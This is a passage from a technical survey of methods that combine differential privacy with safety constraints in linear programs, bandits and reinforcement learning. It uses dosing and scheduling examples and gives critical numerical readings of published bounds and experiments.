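Muñoz Medina and colleagues tested the method on two problems where each person had little effect on the limit. In the first, 1,000 investors each put a private amount between 0 and 1 into a common fund. The manager chose among 28 Dow Jones stocks to minimize the variance of the return while reaching a minimum return. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00025, privacy raised the variance by about 1%. The shift was about 16, or 3% of a typical fund. Strictly, this problem doesn't meet the assumption, because a nearly empty fund could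 not reach the minimum return. The guarantee would need a public lower bound on the fund's size.

The second test concerned ten advertisers with private budgets of about $10 million each. One change in the private data could change the budgets by at most $100. Muñoz Medina and colleagues compared their method with a pure DP baseline that used the same shift but did not cut off the Laplace noise. They report that at small ε the baseline broke many budgets, and their method broke none and earned almost the same revenue. But according to the paper's formulas, the baseline has only about a three-in-a-million chance of breaking a given budget at ε = 1. That chance reaches 10% only when ε is near 0.00004, so the advantage appears only at settings that hardly anyone would use.

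With this baseline, a designer can also choose which guarantee is allowed to fail. In the scheduling example at ε = 1, ordinary Laplace noise with a shift of 13.1 satisfies pure DP but exceeds the staff limit with probability one in a million. Truncated noise with a shift of 14.4 never exceeds the limit, but with probability at most one in a million it reveals more than ε allows. Both reduce the number of procedures by almost the same amount. Truncation makes sense when exceeding the staff limit would be worse than a privacy leak.

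### Private coefficients and objectives

In many problems, people's data affect the coefficients in A as well as the limits. Muñoz Medina and colleagues left open how to protect these coefficients while respecting every constraint. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues, 2024) solved this for variables that cannot be negative. For such variables, raising a coefficient makes a constraint stricter, so the method adds a shift and truncated Laplace noise to each non-zero coefficient and caps the result at the largest value the coefficient could have.

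They tested it on a constrained Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions, earns rewards and has to keep an expected cost below a limit. If the probability that each action leads to each state is known, a linear program can find the best plan. Its variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The safety constraint limits the total visits to dangerous states, weighted by each state's hazard value.

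In the experiment, the agent crossed a grid with some dangerous squares, and the hazard values were private. Each value was 1, and the maximum possible was 3. Over 100 runs, the private plan earned 18.35% less than the best non-private plan at ε = 2 and 9.45% less at ε = 3. Benvenuti and colleagues call ε = 2 strong privacy, but it allows a probability ratio of 7.4, and ε = 3 allows 20. They do not state the experiment's δ.

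Despite these numbers, the protection is narrow. It covers a single coefficient, much as record-level DP covers a single record, and not everything one person contributed. The method also leaves zeros unchanged, so an observer can tell which squares are dangerous, though not how dangerous they are. The private plan always satisfies the constraint, but the constraint only limits an average over many trips.

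*Differentially Private Linear Programming* (Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to programs in which the coefficients, the limits and the objective all depend on a private database. The method divides ε among the three. It tightens the coefficients and limits as before, and adds ordinary Laplace noise to the objective, since a wrong objective can make a plan worse but not unsafe. The proof assumes that the range of the data is public and that some action is safe under every dataset. It also assumes that, under each dataset, some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare, because otherwise any tightening could leave no solution.

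Their main test used another advertising problem, with ten groups of web pages and five advertisers. The prices that advertisers would pay appear in both the objective and the constraints. With these prices private, the paper reports a 65% smaller loss than an earlier method, but does not say which ε between 0.25 and 2 this figure is for. The earlier method comes from *Privately Solving Linear Programs* (Hsu, Roth and colleagues, 2014), which began the study of this subject. That method allows constraint violations by design, and in the test it broke constraints at every ε, up to 51% of them at ε = 0.25. The 65% figure is therefore a comparison with a method that has a different aim and, as Benvenuti and colleagues acknowledge, may fail to converge under strong privacy.

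The absolute losses are more informative. In the table, the 2025 results come from programs with several private terms.

| Test | Private data | ε | δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2024 | Hazard values | 2 | not stated | 18.35% |
| Grid, 2024 | Hazard values | 3 | not stated | 9.45% |
| Grid, 2025 | Hazards and the limit on them | 1 | 0.1 | 0.22% |
| Advertising, 2025 | Prices and budgets | 1 | 0.1 | 28% |
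| Advertising, 2025 | Prices and budgets | 2 | 0.1 | about 20% |

A δ of 0.1 is very weak, since it allows up to a one in ten chance that the ε guarantee fails. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁶ would more than double the shift in the advertising prices under the paper's formula, so the losses at a reasonable δ could be considerably higher.

In the advertising test at ε = 2, the method of Muñoz Medina and colleagues, which protects only the budgets within the constraints, lost 0.5%. Benvenuti and colleagues attribute the 19.5-point difference to the private coefficients. But when they gave the objective 99% of ε rather than a third, the loss at ε = 1 fell from 28% to 17%, even though the constraints then received much more noise. Most of the loss in this problem may therefore come from not knowing which advertisers pay best, and relatively little from keeping within their budgets.

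The losses in the two grid tests differ by a factor of more than 80, although the test with the smaller loss used a smaller ε. The range of possible hazard values probably explains part of this. The largest possible hazard was three times the true one in the 2024 test but only 1.5 times in the 2025 test, so noise could not tighten the constraint as much in 2025. But a narrow range also makes the private data less useful. A planner could give every hazard its largest possible value, which is safe under every dataset and reveals nothing about the private data. Neither paper compares its method with this plan. If this plan also loses only a fraction of a percent in the 2025 grid, there is little reason to use the private data there.

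### When one person sets a whole constraint

These methods work best when one person's data can change the limits only a little. Hsu and colleagues classified linear programs by which part depends on private data and by how much one person can change it. If one person can change each number by at most 1/n, where n is the size of the database, efficient private methods can find nearly optimal solutions that break each constraint only slightly. If one person can arbitrarily change a limit, the objective or a variable's coefficients, no private method is accurate in general.

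In an intermediate case, each person contributes an entire constraint. Suppose a hospital mixes one standard infusion for all its patients, and each patient's record lists the safe limit for each ingredient. The current recipe contains 5 mg of a preservative, and a new patient tolerates only 1 mg. Differential privacy requires that the probability of choosing any given recipe hardly change when this patient's record is added, so the hospital will very likely still use far too much preservative for this patient. Hsu and colleagues used this argument to show that no private method can satisfy every patient's constraint, even approximately. They also found that a private method can satisfy most of the constraints.

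Later research has reduced the number of constraints a private method has to give up. For a general program with d variables, *Solving Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (Ene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lowered it from about d⁹/ε to about d⁴/ε, leaving out logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound grows only in proportion to d, so much better methods may exist. With ten ingredients and ε = 1, d⁴/ε is 10,000, which would be 1% of a million patients, but a hospital with 5,000 patients would get no guarantee.

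Programs whose coefficients and variables are all non-negative, such as those for sharing out a limited supply, have more structure. *Solving Positive Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (Ene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows each constraint a relative error of α. If all constraints are upper limits, or all are minimum requirements, its method breaks about d^1.5/(α^3.5 ε) of them by more than α. This bound grows more slowly with d than the d²/ε that the 2025 method achieves with the same tolerance, but it rises steeply as α shrinks. At a 10% tolerance, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only for programs with more than ten million variables. The paper also gives a bound that depends on the best objective value instead of d and can be much smaller for some programs.

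For a medical system, it also matters whose constraints the method breaks. Joint DP allows a partial solution in which the hospital publishes the private recipe and each patient's device blocks the infusion if the recipe breaks that patient's limits. The decision to block can depend on the patient's own data as long as other patients don't see the decision. Blocking the infusion protects the patient from it but leaves them without it. This solution doesn't work for shared limits, such as a pharmacy's stock, which no single patient can check or avoid.

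### When the limit has to be learned

So far, the database has determined the limit exactly, because the hospital can count its fit staff. A learning system usually has to estimate its limits from a sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error as well as the shift for privacy noise.

Suppose a hospital wants to keep the expected total operating time within 100 hours and knows the durations of 100 past operations, each between 0 and 4 hours. Their average is 1.5 hours, which would allow 66 operations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is below 1.99 hours with 95% confidence, which allows 50. Each patient can change this estimate by at most 0.04 hours, so the truncated Laplace method at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.57 hours on average. The hospital can then schedule about 39 operations. With 10,000 past operations, the margins for sampling error and privacy shrink to 0.05 and 0.006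 hours, and the hospital can schedule 64.

The combined guarantee now holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty, and only if past and future operations come from the same distribution. Truncation still keeps privacy noise from adding to the 5% chance of error.

This method suits averages, which one patient barely affects, but not limits that follow the worst case, which one patient can change substantially. For the app that lowered everyone's dose cap from 12 mg to 9 mg after one patient bled, Δ is at least 3 mg, and the shift at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ is at least 43 mg. Subtracting that from a 12 mg cap gives a negative number, so the app can give only the dose that is safe under every dataset, which may be zero. The impossibility argument also applies here. Whenever one more bleed would lower the cap to 9 mg, a private app that never exceeds the true cap can give doses above 9 mg with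 a probability of at most δ. An app therefore cannot respond fully to a single severe reaction and also keep that reaction private.

Falling back on the always-safe action can also keep a system from learning its safety limit. A hospital that schedules no procedures can still count its staff, but an app that gives everyone a dose of zero learns nothing about higher doses. If the privacy protection forces the app back to zero, it may never collect the data it needs to raise the cap.

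## Choosing safe actions from private feedback

A dosing app that learns about a dose only by giving it faces what theorists call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the learner chooses an action and sees a noisy response to that action alone. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best allowed action. (If actions also change the situation in later rounds, the problem belongs to reinforcement learning.)

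### Learning a limit while staying below it

In a linear bandit, an action is a list of numbers x, and the average response is a weighted sum θ·x with unknown weights θ. Suppose a dose x of a drug lowers a clotting score by θx on average, with the same θ for every patient, and the average drop must not exceed 0.5. Doctors know that θ is at most 1, so they know from the start that doses up to 0.5 are safe. The true θ is 0.5, so doses up to 1 are safe, but the app can't yet confirm that.

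Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, required such a limit to hold in every round, with high probability, and not just in total over the whole run. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, begins with T′ rounds of random actions that are safe for every possible θ. In the example, these are doses up to 0.5. In each later round, it does the following:

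1. Estimate θ by least squares from all past actions and responses.
2. Build a confidence set around the estimate. With high probability, the true θ lies in this set in all rounds at once.
3. Keep only the actions that respect the limit for every θ in the confidence set.
4. From these, choose the action that looks best under the most favourable θ in the set.

If the confidence set contains the true θ, every action that remains after step 3 is safe. This guarantee applies to the average response, so an individual patient may still react more strongly.

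Suppose 10,000 patients have taken a dose of 0.5, and their responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate of θ has a standard error of 0.01. If the estimate is 0.5, a simple 95% bound puts θ below 0.516, and the app can certify doses up to 0.97. Safe-LUCB needs a wider margin because its bound has to hold in all rounds at once.

If the best dose lies exactly on the limit, the app gets close to it but never reaches it. A first phase of T′ rounds locates the limit to within about 1/√T′. Regret over T rounds is therefore of order T′ for the first phase plus T/√T′ for the rest. The two terms balance when T′ is of order T^(2/3), and Amani and colleagues proved a regret bound of that order, up to logarithms. If the best dose lies a known distance inside the limit, their bound falls to order √T, as in a bandit without a safety limit. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T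 is 1,000.

### Adding noise to every response

*The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with local DP. In its setting, a coordinator chooses actions for M users, each with a separate unknown θ_m, and one limit applies to their combined responses. For example, an electricity company might set prices for households without knowing how each will respond, but must keep their combined demand from overloading the grid. The households want to keep their responses private.

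The algorithm, Safe-Private Lin-UCB, also starts with random actions from a set that is safe for every possible θ. It then repeats these steps:

1. The coordinator sends each user an action.
2. User m observes a response between −1 and 1, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_m, and sends only the result.
3. The coordinator estimates each θ_m from the noisy responses and builds a confidence set around it.
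4. It keeps the combinations of actions that respect the shared limit for every θ in the confidence sets, and chooses the most promising one.

After t rounds, the confidence set for user m has radius

β = √(R² + σ_m²) · √(d ln(M(1 + tK²/ν)/δ′)) + S√ν.

R measures how much responses vary naturally, d is the dimension of an action, and K and S are upper bounds on the size of an action and of θ_m. The constant ν stabilizes the least-squares estimate, and δ′ is the accepted probability of error. Privacy affects the formula only through σ_m. The natural variation and the added noise are independent, so their variances add.

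Safety survives at any ε if the radius counts the noise: with probability at least 1 − δ′, every action respects the limit. The cost is caution, and therefore lost reward. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian mechanism needs a standard deviation of

σ = (2/0.5) · √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 19.4,

because a response can change by up to 2. If R is 0.5, the main term of the radius is about 39 times wider than without privacy. Uncertainty shrinks as one over the square root of the number of responses, so the coordinator needs about 1,500 times as much data to recover the same precision. Even with R = 1, the most that responses in this range require, it needs about 380 times as much.

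In the dosing example, this noise would raise the standard error after 10,000 patients from 0.01 to 0.39. The 95% bound on θ would be 1.14, which is worse than the doctors' starting bound of 1, so the app could not certify any dose above the initial 0.5. It would need about 16,000 patients to certify any higher dose and about 15 million to certify a dose of 0.97.

If the app left the noise out of the radius, the nominal 95% bound would fall below the true θ about 48% of the time, and the app would certify unsafe doses.

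### Why corners of the safe set matter

The lost reward also depends on the shape of the safe set. If the coordinator is uncertain about the responses by an amount Δ, it has to choose actions that would remain safe under any error up to Δ. Every side of the safe set then moves inwards by Δ, but the corners move further. In two dimensions, a right-angled corner moves by 1.4Δ and a 20-degree corner by 5.8Δ. With a linear objective, there is always a best action at a corner, so narrow corners can greatly increase the lost reward.

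Zibaie and colleagues describe this effect with sharpness, a measure from earlier work on safe bandits without privacy. It is the largest distance from any point in the original set to the nearest point in the reduced one. They calculated it exactly for a simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. Their simplex has a lower limit on each response y_m and the shared limit

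y₁/c₁ + y₂/c₂ + … + y_M/c_M ≤ ½.

A user with a small c_m uses up the shared limit quickly. For this set, regret grows at most as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Amani and colleagues' bound has the same exponent without privacy, so the exponent comes from the safety limit. Privacy raises the constant, which grows with the noise as (R² + σ²)^(1/3). With the numbers above, privacy makes the regret bound about 11 times higher.

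### Less privacy for users with tighter limits

Users can add different amounts of noise. Zibaie and colleagues fixed a regret budget and looked for noise levels at which no user could gain privacy without another losing some. They found one such allocation, in which each user's total noise √(R² + σ_m²) is proportional to c_m. If responses have no natural variation, the added privacy noise is proportional to c_m. Users facing tighter limits therefore get less privacy.

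Suppose three users share the limit y₁ + 4y₂ + 2y₃ ≤ ½, so that c is 1, ¼ and ½. If the first user has ε = 0.5, the proportional allocation gives the second ε = 2 and the third ε = 1. This allocation helps by lowering the sharpness. In units scaled to each user's uncertainty, the sharpness formula gives 13.1Δ if all three users add as much noise as the first, and 5.2Δ under the proportional allocation.

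In the electricity example, a household on a weak part of the grid could get less privacy because of its location. Safety doesn't require this, since the radius accounts for each user's noise, whatever its size. A company could give every household the same privacy and accept a larger loss of reward. The theorem is about an upper bound on regret, and actual regret may behave differently.

To check the allocation, Zibaie and colleagues simulated these three users over 30,000 rounds. They assigned noise multipliers of ¼, ½ and 1 to the users in all six orders, and repeated this with the best action at three corners. On average, the proportional allocation had the lowest regret and the reverse order had the highest. Each run used the same three noise levels, so the experiment compares ways of distributing noise and does not measure how much privacy increases regret overall.

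Users in the simulation also had almost no privacy. The most protected user had ε = 2 and δ = 0.9, which allows the ε guarantee to fail up to 90% of the time. The noise added to this user's responses had a standard deviation of 0.41, while the responses themselves could differ by up to 1. An attacker who saw a single report and guessed which of the two most different responses produced it would be right 89% of the time for this user, and practically always for the least protected one. At the same ε, a δ of 10⁻⁵ would require six times as much noise.

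### Protecting one response or a whole history

The stated privacy guarantee covers one response in one round, but each household responds in every round. Adding up the guarantees for 30,000 rounds, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, gives a total ε of 15,000 and a total δ of 0.3. Zero-concentrated DP gives a tighter total ε of about 250 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is still too large to provide meaningful protection. If a household's average response stayed the same, anyone with all its reports could average out the noise and estimate that average to within 0.22, with 95% confidence.

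Zibaie and colleagues say they protect individual responses but not θ_m, which describes how strongly a household reacts to prices. The coordinator has to learn θ_m to choose good actions.

To protect a household's entire history at ε = 0.5, each response would need √30,000, or about 173, times as much noise. The average of all 30,000 reports would then have a standard error of 19.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Running the system longer wouldn't help, because the noise per response would have to grow with the number of rounds. The coordinator could never learn enough to leave the initial safe set.

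This problem doesn't arise when many people share the same θ and each reports once, as in the dosing example, because protecting a person's single response protects everything they contribute.

### When the right action depends on the patient

The examples so far assumed that every patient has the same safe dose. A contextual bandit allows for differences between patients by showing the learner a context, such as a patient's genes, before it chooses. Shariff and Sheffet (2018) proved in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* that ordinary DP for the whole list of actions then makes good treatment impossible, because regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for any ε below ln 2 and δ below 0.25.

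Their proof uses two actions and two contexts. Suppose drug A works only for patients with a certain genetic marker and drug B only for those without it, and half of all patients have the marker. Let u be the probability that a patient with the marker gets drug B, and v the probability that a patient without it gets drug A. Differential privacy requires

1 − u ≤ e^ε v + δ and 1 − v ≤ e^ε u + δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives

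u + v ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the average patient has at least a 38% chance of getting the wrong drug. This is true however many patients came before, and even if the learner already knows which drug suits whom. If the wrong drug is dangerous, this is a safety failure as well as lost reward.

Joint DP avoids this by letting a patient's own treatment depend on that patient's own context. Shariff and Sheffet's algorithm adds noise to the running sums from which it estimates θ. It then chooses a treatment using the private estimate and the current patient's unprotected context. This patient's data affects later patients' treatments only through the noisy sums.

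A tree of partial sums keeps the noise small. The operator adds up records in pairs, then in groups of four, eight and so on, and adds noise once to each group's sum. With 30,000 patients, each record enters at most 16 sums, and each running total combines at most 16 of them. The table shows how much this improves on local noise when the learner only has to estimate the average response to one dose. It lists standard errors at ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and R = 0.5, with an upper bound for the tree.

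| Patients | Sampling error | Tree noise, trusted operator | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.019 |

With a million patients, tree noise is no larger than ordinary sampling error, while local noise is still 39 times as large.

The full contextual problem is harder because the learner must also add noise to a matrix that records which actions it has tried. Shariff and Sheffet simulated it with 25 actions in five dimensions, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. The private versions took up to about 20 million rounds for their regret to level off, and by then it was so high that the non-private algorithm's regret was invisible on the same graph. Joint DP therefore makes learning possible, but their 2018 algorithm needed very many users.

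### When other people can see the action

Joint DP does not hide what a patient's own action reveals. In the two-drug example, anyone who sees the prescription can tell whether the patient has the genetic marker.

Laro, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations*, discuss streaming and advertising services, which cannot keep their actions secret because they need exact records of what each user saw to pay creators or bill advertisers. The law doesn't permit noise in those counts, so Laro and colleagues add it to the choice of item. A user's device scores each of *a* items with the user's private data, then picks the best one with probability e^ε/(*a* − 1 + e^ε) and each of the others with probability 1/(*a* − 1 + e^ε). The server can then see the chosen item, while the data behind the choice stays differentially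 private.

With ten items and ε = 1, the user gets the best one only 23% of the time. Cutting the list to three items raises this to 58%. That may be acceptable for songs, but choosing randomly between drugs brings back the high error rate of ordinary DP. Randomizing also requires every item on the list to be safe for every user. As with hard limits, pure DP rules out any action that would be unsafe for someone with a different context.

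The timing of updates can also leak information about users. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) studies a learner that updates its policy only when a new context would add enough information, so whether a user triggers an update depends on that user's context and on earlier users' data. The paper proves that a noisy tree protects each user's data against anyone who sees the update times from all other rounds. A dosing app that visibly raises its dose cap as it learns would need a similar proof.

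### The best current regret bounds

Research since 2025 has greatly reduced the theoretical performance loss from joint DP. *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for which this loss hardly grows with the number of rounds, if contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Adversarial Contextual Bandits via Private Online Confidence Oracles* (Saha, Abernethy and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition, so its bound holds even if an opponent chooses the contexts. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) extends the work from linear models to any finite class F of candidate prediction rules. Its method collects data in batches of doubling length and fits only one model to each batch, so privacy losses do not add up across batches.

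The table leaves out constants and logarithms. A is the number of actions, and |F| is the number of candidate rules.

| Work | Privacy | Contexts | Regret bound | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariff and Sheffet | Joint DP | Any | d√T + d^(3/4)√(T/ε) | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Joint DP | Random | d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Local DP | Random | √(d⁵T)/ε | No |
| Sarmasarkar | Joint DP | Any | d√T + d√(T/ε) | No |
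| Attias and colleagues | DP for the released models and policies | Random | √(AT ln\|F\|) · (1 + 1/√ε) | No |
| Saha and colleagues | Joint DP | Any | d√T + d²/ε | No |
| Zibaie and colleagues | Local DP, single responses | None | T^(2/3) for a simplex | Yes |

For linear models with arbitrary contexts, Saha and colleagues' bound is the best of these. With five dimensions, a million rounds and ε = 0.1, the term for ordinary learning is 5,000. The privacy term is about 10,600 in Shariff and Sheffet's 2018 bound and 250 in the new one, though the missing constants and logarithms could change these numbers a lot. Shariff and Sheffet add noise as if one record could change the sums equally in every direction. Saha and colleagues improve on this by grouping records by how uncertain the learner was about them, then rescaling the sums so that directions where one record matters less get less noise.

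Local DP cannot match this. For a setting with S types of user, A actions and K users, *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026) proves that every method with ε up to 1 can have regret of order S√(AK)/ε, which is √S/ε times the non-private rate. With 100 types of patient and ε = 0.5, the factor is 20, however many patients there are.

None of the contextual bounds in the table includes a safety limit. Saha and colleagues' method already provides part of what a safe version would need, because it produces a private estimate and an error margin for every combination of context and action. With high probability, all the margins are valid at once. If the safety outcome follows the same linear model, a learner could discard every action whose margin crosses the limit. Joint DP would still hold, because this check uses only private outputs and the patient's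 own context.

However, the regret bound would not carry over, because its proof relies on the learner being free to choose the action with the highest plausible reward. A safe learner has to skip that action if it can't yet prove it safe. The bound on total uncertainty also covers only the actions the learner takes, so it gives little information about the untried doses the learner would need to certify. Attias and colleagues found in experiments that extra exploration can help when privacy is strict, but a safe learner can explore only actions it has already proved safe, and strict privacy leaves fewer of them.

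Researchers have also combined privacy with fairness between patients. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *DP-NCB*, measure a trial's success by the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards, which drops sharply if any patient's expected reward is very low. With a trusted operator, privacy adds only a small term of order k/(εT) to the per-round regret for k drugs and T patients. But this goal sets no limit on harm to any one patient, and the algorithm starts by assigning drugs at random. For a million patients and ε = 0.5, the random phase ends only when one drug has about 810,000 good outcomes, compared with about 200,000 without the privacy term. With two drugs, each would go to about half a million patients, so the random phase would last the whole trial.

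## Reinforcement learning with private users and dangerous states

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that affect later options, unlike those in a bandit problem. Warfarin dosing is an example, because too high a dose today can leave the patient close to bleeding tomorrow, when a previously safe dose may be dangerous.

In the episodic version, each user takes part in one episode of H steps. At every step the learner sees the user's state, chooses one of A actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The user then moves to one of S possible states, with probabilities that depend on the current state, the action and the step. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from earlier users. It looks for a good policy, a rule that gives an action for every state at every step.

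Suppose a dosing app treats each patient for ten days (H = 10), distinguishes 20 states of health (S = 20) and chooses from five possible doses (A = 5). It earns a reward of 1 for each day the patient's blood clots normally.

### Limits on expected harm

A constrained decision process adds a cost for harm. If c_h is the harm on day h and C is the budget, the policy must satisfy

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ C.

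If each day of bleeding has a cost of 1 and C = 0.5, a policy may cause at most half a day of bleeding per patient on average. Planning with a linear program requires knowing the transition probabilities, but the app has to stay within the budget while it is still learning them.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to judge a learner that sometimes exceeds its budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and the learner's policy has an expected cost of 0.9 for one patient and 0.1 for the next. A soft measure adds up the differences from the budget, which cancel out here. A hard measure counts only the excess, which is 0.4. A zero-violation guarantee means that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained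 MDPs* (2021) gave the first algorithm with such a guarantee whose regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes.

Even a zero-violation guarantee limits only an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also lists stricter limits, such as requiring a cost to stay below a threshold every day with probability one.

### Private counters

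Vietri and colleagues gave the first reinforcement learning algorithm with joint DP and a regret bound. Their algorithm, PUCB, keeps three kinds of running total for every combination of state, action and step:

- how many users were in that state at that step and received that action,
- how much reward they earned,
- how many of them moved on to each possible next state.

The dosing app would need 22,000 such counters. Like the private bandit algorithms, each counter uses a tree of partial sums to produce a new noisy total after every patient. A patient is in only one state per day, so one patient's data can change at most ten of the visit counters. The noise therefore must grow with the number of days but not with the number of counters. PUCB runs each counter with privacy parameter ε/(3H).

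The app achieves joint DP by computing its policy from the noisy totals alone, then applying it to the current patient's true state.

With high probability, every noisy total stays within

E_ε = (3H/ε) · ln((2SAH + S²AH)/β′) · (ln T)^(5/2)

of the true one throughout the run, where T is the number of users and β′ sets the accepted probability of error. PUCB uses this margin to decide how much to explore. It estimates the total reward that would follow from each action and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If the noisy visit count ñ is below 2E_ε, the bonus is H, the largest total reward possible. Above that, the bonus is the sum of a term for sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√ñ, and a term for privacy noise:

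(1 + SH) · (3E_ε/ñ + 2E_ε²/ñ²).

PUCB caps the estimate at H and chooses the action with the highest result.

For a million patients with ε = 1 and β′ = 0.05, E_ε is 30 × 13.0 × 709, or about 277,000, so a dose needs a noisy count of about 553,000 in one state on one day before its bonus can fall below its maximum. But the noise term stays above 10 until the count reaches about 17 million, so with a million patients PUCB would rate every dose in every state at the maximum of 10 and have no basis for choosing between them.

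The problem is partly that the formula overstates the noise. Each counter's noise has a standard deviation of at most about 3,800. A more careful calculation shows that, with 95% probability, all 22,000 counters stay within about 35,000 of their true values at all times, which is an eighth of E_ε.

### Why the privacy cost fades in the long run

Vietri and colleagues state that PUCB's regret over T users is at most of order

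H²√(SAT) + (SAH³ + S²AH³)/ε,

leaving out logarithms. They also prove that any method with joint DP must, on some problems, have regret of order

√(HSAT) + SAH ln(T)/ε.

In both bounds, the privacy term grows only logarithmically with T. As in the statistical tests with central DP, the error from noise shrinks as 1/n after n visits to a state, while the sampling error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. When these errors are summed over all users, the noise contributes a term of order log T and sampling a term of order √T.

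However, the learning term may exceed the privacy term only after millions of patients. In the dosing example at ε = 1, the upper bound after a million patients has a learning term of 1 million and a privacy term of 2.1 million. The two terms are equal at about 4.4 million patients, and after 100 million patients the learning term is almost five times the privacy term.

*Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) found gaps in the proof for PUCB and argued that its first term needs an extra factor of √S. It also gave another algorithm that achieves the bound claimed for PUCB. *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) then lowered the first term to the best rate possible without privacy. The full bound matches that rate once ε exceeds S^1.5 A^0.5 H² divided by the square root of the total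 number of steps. For the dosing app at ε = 1, that takes about 40 million patients.

Under local DP, privacy multiplies the regret by a factor that does not shrink as the number of users grows. In Chowdhury and Zhou's bound, the privacy term is S^1.5 A^0.5 H/ε times the ordinary term, or 2,000 times in the dosing example. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* narrowed the range of possible regret for problems whose transition probabilities are the same at every step. For ε up to 1, the unavoidable regret is of order HS√(AK)/ε over K users, and the paper's algorithm achieves H²S²√(AK)/ε. With the app's numbers, local DP multiplies regret by between 4.5 and 890 at ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

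Even joint DP can significantly worsen regret bounds when there are too many states to count. *Differentially Private Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (Luyo, Garcelon and colleagues, 2021) studied linear models that share information between states. For one common type, its regret bound under joint DP grows as K^(3/5), compared with √K without privacy. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) obtained the same K^(3/5) rate for a much wider class of models. It also identified fundamental gaps in recent papers that claimed better bounds for the linear case.

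### Optimism and caution

Regret is a total over all patients, so it doesn't show which patients bear the losses from learning. It is the same whether a thousand patients each lose one good day or a hundred patients each lose all ten of theirs. It also doesn't show how serious a lost day was, whether the patient had a mildly disappointing result or a haemorrhage.

This matters because PUCB is optimistic, meaning that it tries actions with few recorded visits because they might be excellent. Privacy noise makes more actions look uncertain, so PUCB explores more. If a dose is rarely given to patients close to bleeding, PUCB will keep choosing it for them until it has enough data.

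A safe learner has to do the opposite. Suppose it also counts harm, with the same error margin E as for the other counters. If the noisy totals are c̃ cases of harm among ñ visits, the average harm in the data could be as high as

(c̃ + E)/(ñ − E).

Vietri and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to find the highest plausible reward. The learner can apply it to harm instead, to find which actions to avoid. If ñ is no larger than E, the learner has to assume the greatest possible harm.

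Suppose the app has given a dose 300,000 times in one state on one day, with harm in 3,000 cases, or 1%. With the smaller margin of 35,000, the learner can show only that the harm rate is below about 14%. Suppose instead that the app has given a dose to 1,000 patients in a rare, dangerous state, with harm in ten cases. Without privacy, Hoeffding's inequality puts the harm rate below 4.9% with 95% confidence. With private counters, the learner can't rule out a rate of 100%, because a count of 1,000 is well within the noise. Privacy noise therefore distorts counts most in rare states, where a safety proof most needs them to be reliable.

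A learner that avoids an action also can't collect data about it. Yu and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the budget, which leaves some room for exploration. Suppose the standard treatment causes 0.3 days of bleeding on average and the budget is 0.5. An untested dose could cause bleeding on all ten days, so the app can give it to at most 2% of patients. The app would have to treat at least 1.7 million patients for the number of visits to exceed the margin of 35,000, even if every patient started in the same state.

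These proofs would be hard to use in practice even without privacy protection. Yu and colleagues' algorithm has none, and its safety margin still contains very large constants. In the dosing example, one term of the margin stays above ten days of harm until a dose has more than 20 billion visits. The constants are there to make the proof work and are a poor guide to how cautious a well-designed learner would need to be.

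### No method yet combines the two guarantees

As of December 2026, no published method appears to combine joint or local DP with a proved bound on constraint violations when the transition probabilities are unknown.

| Work | Privacy | Learns unknown transitions | Proved limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietri and colleagues | Joint DP | Yes | No |
| Chowdhury and Zhou | Joint or local DP | Yes | No |
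| Yu and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes, in every episode |
| Zibaie and colleagues | Local DP, single responses | No, a bandit without states | Yes |
| Benvenuti and colleagues | DP for hazards and limits | No, assumes they are known | Yes |

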